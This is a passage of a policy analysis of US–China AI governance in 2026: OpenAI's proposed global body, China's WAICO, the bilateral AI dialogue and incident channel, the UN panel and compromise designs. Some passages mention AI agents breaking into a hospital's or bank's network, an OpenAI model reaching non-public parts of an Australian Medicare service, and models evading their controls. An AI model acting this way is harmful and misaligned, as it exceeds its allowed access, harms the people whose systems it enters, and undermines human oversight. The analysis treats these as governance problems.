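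The accusation would cause trouble in Altman's forum, where access depends on following the rules. If the rules banned distillation, some Chinese companies would already be accused of breaking them. Much of the evidence would be in the usage records of the American companies accusing them. China would want an independent investigator, and OpenAI has not proposed one.

### OpenAI's letters to Washington

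Chris Lehane suggested that China might participate in a global body, but less than seven months earlier he had written to Kratsios at the White House to ask for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year to close an "electron gap" with China and "fuel American AI dominance" (Lehane, 2025). He noted that China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States 51. One of his proposals, which opens with the words "Counter the PRC", was for federal grants and loans to American manufacturers.

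Companies often appeal to national rivalry when they want public money, and Chinese officials may discount the letter for that reason. But Lehane is also the main spokesman for the global body. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether OpenAI wants shared rules or an American victory, and could find support for either answer in Lehane's writings.

### Who could attend, and who would run the work

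Li included restrictions on talent exchange among AI's problems, according to News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation*. A 2020 US proclamation barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the country if they had ties to institutions that Washington linked to China's military. On the Chinese side, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. A US-led body could avoid many of these travel restrictions by meeting in Geneva or Singapore.

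Changing the venue would not remove American limits on sharing technology. When the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could discuss technical details with Huawei's engineers at standards meetings, and some held back. The department did not issue a rule clearly allowing these discussions until June 2020. Its blacklist also includes Chinese AI companies such as SenseTime and iFlytek, so an AI standards body with Chinese members would need a similar exemption from the start.

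CAISI, which would coordinate the September standards, belongs to the same department. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models behind American models in performance and security. It also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The findings may well be correct, but Beijing would hardly trust a branch of the department that runs the chip controls to grade Chinese laboratories.

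China would probably also see the September group as an extension of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by late June 2026, and at least five of the ten countries on OpenAI's list belong to it: Australia, Britain, Germany, India and Japan. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group in Washington, told Fortune (2026) that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. However, Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and signed the WAICO treaty, so joining one group does not rule out joining the other.

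### The case that China could accept

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Its leaders regularly warn about loss of control. CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) reports that Li told the 2025 conference AI must remain a tool that humans control. A year later Xi asked for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. On 14 September 2026 Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates the classification of risks and recommends technical countermeasures. These subjects overlap considerably with OpenAI's September standards on human oversight and incidents.

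Chinese institutions have also proposed joint work on testing. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, asked organizations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating large models. It made the request in July 2026 at a summit of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. Beijing's objection to OpenAI's standards may therefore be more about who runs the work than about the work itself.

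Some Chinese experts who dislike American policy still see room for cooperation. The Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute accuses Washington of seeking dominance through export controls and exclusive groups. Yet according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the institute lists six areas where the two countries could work together, including harmonizing civilian technical standards and jointly governing AI models that could help make biological weapons. Yao's team similarly recommends "drawing clear red lines on security issues".

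Scientists have gone further than officials. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Venice in September 2024. In a joint statement, they warned that losing human control of AI could be catastrophic and called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. This is close to Lehane's idea of linking safety institutes, but without an American leader. The scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, which does not accept foreign inspection of a Chinese laboratory in any of the official statements.

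Membership would also give China influence over standards that could affect its companies even if it stayed out. If Germany or South Korea wrote OpenAI's common tests into law, a Chinese developer selling there would have to pass them. As a member, China could object to the tests while they were being drafted, for example if they rated open models as riskier simply because anyone can download them.

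China already tolerates several kinds of American leadership elsewhere.

| Kind of leadership | Where China accepts it | Difficulty in an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Convening the founders | IAEA | China would want to help write the rules |
| Heading the staff | World Bank, where by custom the president is American | CAISI's staff work for the US government |
| Holding a veto | IMF, for changes to its basic rules | A veto could protect American laboratories from limits that bound Chinese ones |
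| Doing the technical work | Internet standards, which American engineers began | The tests could reveal secrets or favor American models |
| Controlling technology | Engines for the C919 airliner, which need American export licenses | Washington is withholding the best chips |

### How far the IAEA precedent carries

Beijing did not join the IAEA until 1984, and the delay was only partly its choice. The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971. Beijing then waited another 13 years, until it was preparing to build nuclear power stations and wanted foreign reactors. By then it had had nuclear weapons for two decades, and it joined as a legal equal of the United States.

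Beijing similarly denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 as an attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union to preserve their nuclear monopoly, much as it now complains of monopoly in AI. It joined the treaty in 1992 as one of five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

These cases suggest that China prefers to join an institution after it has mastered the technology and can enter as an equal. It is only months behind on AI models but much further behind on computing power, so it might again choose to wait. Waiting would put China at a disadvantage this time, because the other members would be setting standards for a technology that Chinese companies already export.

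The World Trade Organization is a better precedent for joining on unequal terms. In 2001, after 15 years of negotiation, China accepted conditions that most members did not face, including special reviews of its compliance and rules that made it easier for other countries to tax its exports. In return it got secure access to foreign markets. The white paper confirms that China is still trying to join the main trans-Pacific trade agreement, whose rules the United States largely shaped before pulling out in 2017. Beijing will evidently accept rules that others wrote if the reward is large enough, but OpenAI has offered it nothing of comparable value.

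China would therefore probably refuse to join the September group as a latecomer, though its laboratories might quietly adopt some of the tests. It could consider the May version if Washington convened the talks but China helped write the rules, the staff worked for all members, and the body had some link to the UN, such as the IAEA's reporting to the General Assembly. A body with power to slow development would have to restrict American laboratories as much as Chinese ones, and Beijing would probably also ask for relief from chip controls.

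### What Beijing would have to change in WAICO

To draw the United States into WAICO, China would first have to give the organization a serious role in frontier safety and let Chinese laboratories share test results that American officials could not get by downloading the published models. The Zhongjiao institute already describes WAICO as a place to coordinate risk classifications for large models and responses to cross-border AI attacks. The classifications could fit under the treaty's work on governance rules, but none of the treaty's six functions clearly covers responses to attacks.

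The voting rules would be harder to change. A smaller board with reserved seats for the leading AI countries, as at the IAEA, would appeal to Washington more than one vote among about 40. Creating such a board would presumably require amending the treaty, and China would have to explain to the other members why they were losing their equal vote despite the principle of sovereign equality.

Beijing might also have to stop using WAICO as a platform against export controls. Xi's criticism of the controls appeals to governments that fear losing access to American technology. China would be giving up that argument to admit a member that could obstruct its plans.

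So far Beijing has shown little interest in making such changes. It has invited all countries to join, but no specific offer to Washington has come to light. However, the Chinese experts Yao and Chen discussed the prospects for practical US–China cooperation within WAICO in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy recorded after the July conference.

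The government itself prefers to deal with Washington separately. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether a new AI dialogue between the two countries meant China was moving towards the American model of governance. He replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States through the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In the remarks the newspaper published, he did not suggest holding those talks in WAICO.

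## What the two governments have agreed to so far

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They negotiated these arrangements directly, outside both OpenAI's proposal and WAICO, and the United States tightened its chip controls during the talks. Both governments also belong to larger forums that deal with AI, including a UN dialogue that the US government regards with suspicion. These actions are better evidence of what each government will accept than speeches are.

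### From Beijing to New York

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting such models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Non-state actors were an easy place to start because neither government had to admit that its own laboratories might be dangerous. Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and he thought that lead was why Beijing wanted to talk.

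The Chinese account was more general. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol in the remarks Xinhua published.

Officials then took four months to arrange the talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University researcher called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue while frontier AI incidents multiplied. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the Biden-era talks modest.

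On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Reuters had reported two weeks earlier that Bessent would lead the first formal AI talks of Trump's second term. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of an account of trade talks.

In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, with specialists in AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China treated those talks more as a way to stabilize the whole relationship. The Trump administration moved towards the Chinese approach by choosing its Treasury secretary as negotiator. Bessent and He Lifeng can reach their presidents quickly, which specialists often cannot. But they also negotiate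 over tariffs and chips, so either government could delay work on AI safety to win concessions on trade.

### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi came to Washington a few days later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for the incident channel before the two presidents met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Each government instead published its own account. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) online shortly before midnight in Washington on 25 September, and China's readout followed on 26 September. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese text as one page long and light on details.

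| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The accounts in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) agree on substance. Both governments called the November session the "next" one, so they apparently counted New York as the first. Neither government promised to limit a model, open a laboratory or share test results.

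The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said the presidents had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China kept using the older term. The difference is probably harmless in a meeting's title, but it could cause trouble in the rules for the AI safety channel, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, while most researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability. A Chinese official who read "SI incidents" in the researchers' sense could conclude that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a bank did not qualify.

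Washington gave way on a different word, "respect". In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, the two countries were to build their relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American version was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which is also Xi's wording. Beijing cares about being treated as an equal, and the administration could add the word without giving anything up.

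### Bessent's agenda for November

China said little more about the dialogue that autumn. According to Beijing Daily, a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning referred him to the department in charge, which she did not name.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for overseeing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He added that cooperating would not mean their interests always matched. Bessent said Trump had ordered the dialogue himself, in remarks quoted by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

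These subjects resemble the testing and human oversight in OpenAI's September standards. The administration was therefore ready to discuss with China some of what OpenAI had proposed to discuss without China. However, the agenda is Bessent's. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

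Meanwhile, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list, saying they wanted to reduce the risk of AI escaping control or spreading improperly. American officials defend their chip controls in similar terms. If the proposal becomes law, Beijing will find it harder to argue that such controls always misuse national security as a justification, and the two governments will have one more subject to discuss.

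### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI safety when they met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, despite setbacks to cooperation the preceding Monday. That day, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Beijing may want relief from chip controls before it joins a US-led body, but it evidently does not require that relief before holding talks.

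At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against safety risks (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi also said AI must always remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account contains no specific mechanism for AI safety. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained open.

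The next day, Bessent described a more definite result, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China confirms this, the agreement would go well beyond Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But Xinhua did not report such an agreement, and Bessent himself spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. The first wording would rule out a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not. A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

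It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Yonhap interpreted the September wording as referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Two days before that meeting, the governments had not announced a date for a separate session, and no report of one had been found by 5 December. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may have decided that the presidents' conversation was enough, in which case the regular dialogue has so far taken place only as part of a trade negotiation and part of a summit.

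The presidents' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade is likely to dominate it, since they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

### How the incident channel would work

Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one. Suppose an AI agent that an American laboratory is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The laboratory has to notice and tell the US government. An official in Washington then has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report and reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act, while the hospital may need to disconnect its computers within minutes.

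Governments can't pass on a company's warning to each other until the company gives it, and that first step could easily be the slowest. In June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, so the delay did little damage.

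A late or confusing alert could also be dangerous. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government could also break into a network on purpose and then use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Its rival would want to see the agent's logs before believing this, and the logs might reveal how the model worked.

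Even a well-designed communication line can go unanswered. China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Wu reported that the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but neither government has explained how the military lines would connect to the AI line.

Both countries have accepted much more precise rules for nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments negotiated a convention on early notification through the IAEA, and China and the United States joined within about two years. A member must report an accident at once if it releases radioactive material that could cross a border and threaten safety in another state. The convention lists the facts to report, such as the time, place and likely cause. Each member must also name a contact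 point available around the clock.

| Practical question | Nuclear accident convention | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the call? | A named contact point, available at all hours | Not announced |
| What triggers an alert? | A release that could affect safety across a border | Not announced |
| What must the sender report? | A set list of facts | Not announced |
| What happens next? | The sender updates its report and answers requests for information | Not announced |

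An AI version would need a different trigger, because software has no equivalent of a radiation reading. Governments could use visible effects, such as an agent entering a computer system in the other country without permission. They would have more trouble with a model that evades its controls but never leaves the laboratory. OpenAI's proposed levels of severity could help with the easier cases, and China could use them without joining a US-led body.

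### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, not as government representatives, and no more than two may have the same nationality. They assess the evidence on AI in an annual report, which may not prescribe policies and does not cover military AI. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the report and compare their approaches. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027.

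The United States allowed both bodies to be created, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's members, while China voted in favor. Two American and two Chinese experts joined the panel anyway. The vote gave Washington no control over the American experts' conclusions.

China has good reasons to support both bodies. They fit its claim that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, they give developing countries a voice, and they cannot restrict a Chinese laboratory. Beijing can also use the panel's findings, such as the panel's estimate of the American lead in computing power, to support its arguments.

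The administration opposed the panel but set up the dialogue with China, although neither is binding. It apparently objects more to the UN's involvement than to discussing AI risks with Beijing. Washington could therefore reject a global body even if it imposed no duties, but might accept a narrower arrangement with more practical content.

### What both governments have accepted

China and the United States also cooperate, with much less publicity, on AI standards. Their national standards bodies both belong to the technical committee on AI run jointly by two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC. The American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat, and the committee held its first full meeting in Beijing in April 2018. China has therefore worked with an American secretariat for years, but it had a vote on every draft, which OpenAI's September plan does not offer.

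| Arrangement | United States | China | Who leads | Binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Agreed | Agreed | Neither | None announced |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Neither | None announced |
| Human control of military AI | Announced by Bessent | Not in Xinhua's account | Neither | None announced |
| UN scientific panel | Voted against its members | Voted for them | Neither | None |
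| UN Global Dialogue | Let the UN create it | Supports it | Neither | None |
| ISO and IEC committee | Member | Member | American secretariat, equal votes | None |

None of these arrangements gives either government authority over the other, and each can leave or stop cooperating with little consequence. The arrangements require officials' time, some travel and perhaps a small staff. The incident channel could become riskier for the governments, because an honest warning might embarrass a company or expose a weakness. That may be one reason they announced it in one sentence and have not yet published any rules for it.

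Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable than a friendship between two presidents. If officials begin to meet for the AI dialogue without waiting for a summit, that will support his view.

### Compromise designs

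The United States and China could address the dispute over leadership by chairing the organization jointly. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. Joint chairs would meet Beijing's demand not to rank below Washington, but would not satisfy Trump, who thinks the leading country should not share its position. Other countries, such as Brazil or India, could also object to permanent American and Chinese chairs, much as China once objected to the nuclear treaty.

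Joint chairs also let either side stop the work, and they do not keep a government from leaving. An American and a Chinese scientist led the physical science group of the UN's climate panel for its widely respected 2007 report. Trump included that panel in his January 2026 withdrawal order.

In *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison suggested that the United States and China begin by themselves, holding talks between their leaders and forming an advisory group of scientists from both countries. An international agency comparable to the IAEA could come later. The first negotiation would be much simpler with two governments than with 40. This approach also addresses the American complaint that limits would bind only American companies. Other countries would still get rules they did not write, which conflicts with China's principle of sovereign equality, although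 Beijing has been flexible about that principle when it had a privileged seat.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI, published a much more demanding proposal in November 2025. Under its draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing used to train a model far below what frontier developers now use. Members would track chips and check how their owners used them. The draft addresses leadership and the free-rider problem, but it would need verification methods that are not yet reliable and a willingness to stop, which Trump has ruled out.

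Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organization that would certify countries instead of companies in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), to avoid putting foreign inspectors in private laboratories. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check that each government's rules and enforcement met a common minimum. Members would restrict trade in AI products and components with countries that failed. This resembles aviation safety regulation. But someone would still have to write the minimum standard. China would also see the trade restrictions as similar to the export controls it already opposes, and the United States would have to accept that its companies could lose markets if it failed the check.

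Governments could carry out a modest version of the Venice scientists' idea by linking their testing agencies in a technical network, without founding a new organization. CAISI and Britain's institute could work with the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of Chinese research institutions formed in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. WAICO could join through a working group if its members created one. Each side would keep its own organization, so neither would have to accept the other's leadership, and the US Senate would not need to approve a treaty.

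The network could start with models that anyone can download. An American and a Chinese team might each test how much the same published model helps with cyberattacks, then compare their scores and find out why they differed. Neither would have to reveal an unpublished model, though they would need to keep the most dangerous test questions secret. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan also thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that does not expose sensitive details, but he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

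Such a network could also make the incident channel more useful, because people who have tested models together are more likely to agree on what counts as a serious failure. But it would not show either government what the other's laboratories are training now, and it could not make either side stop training.
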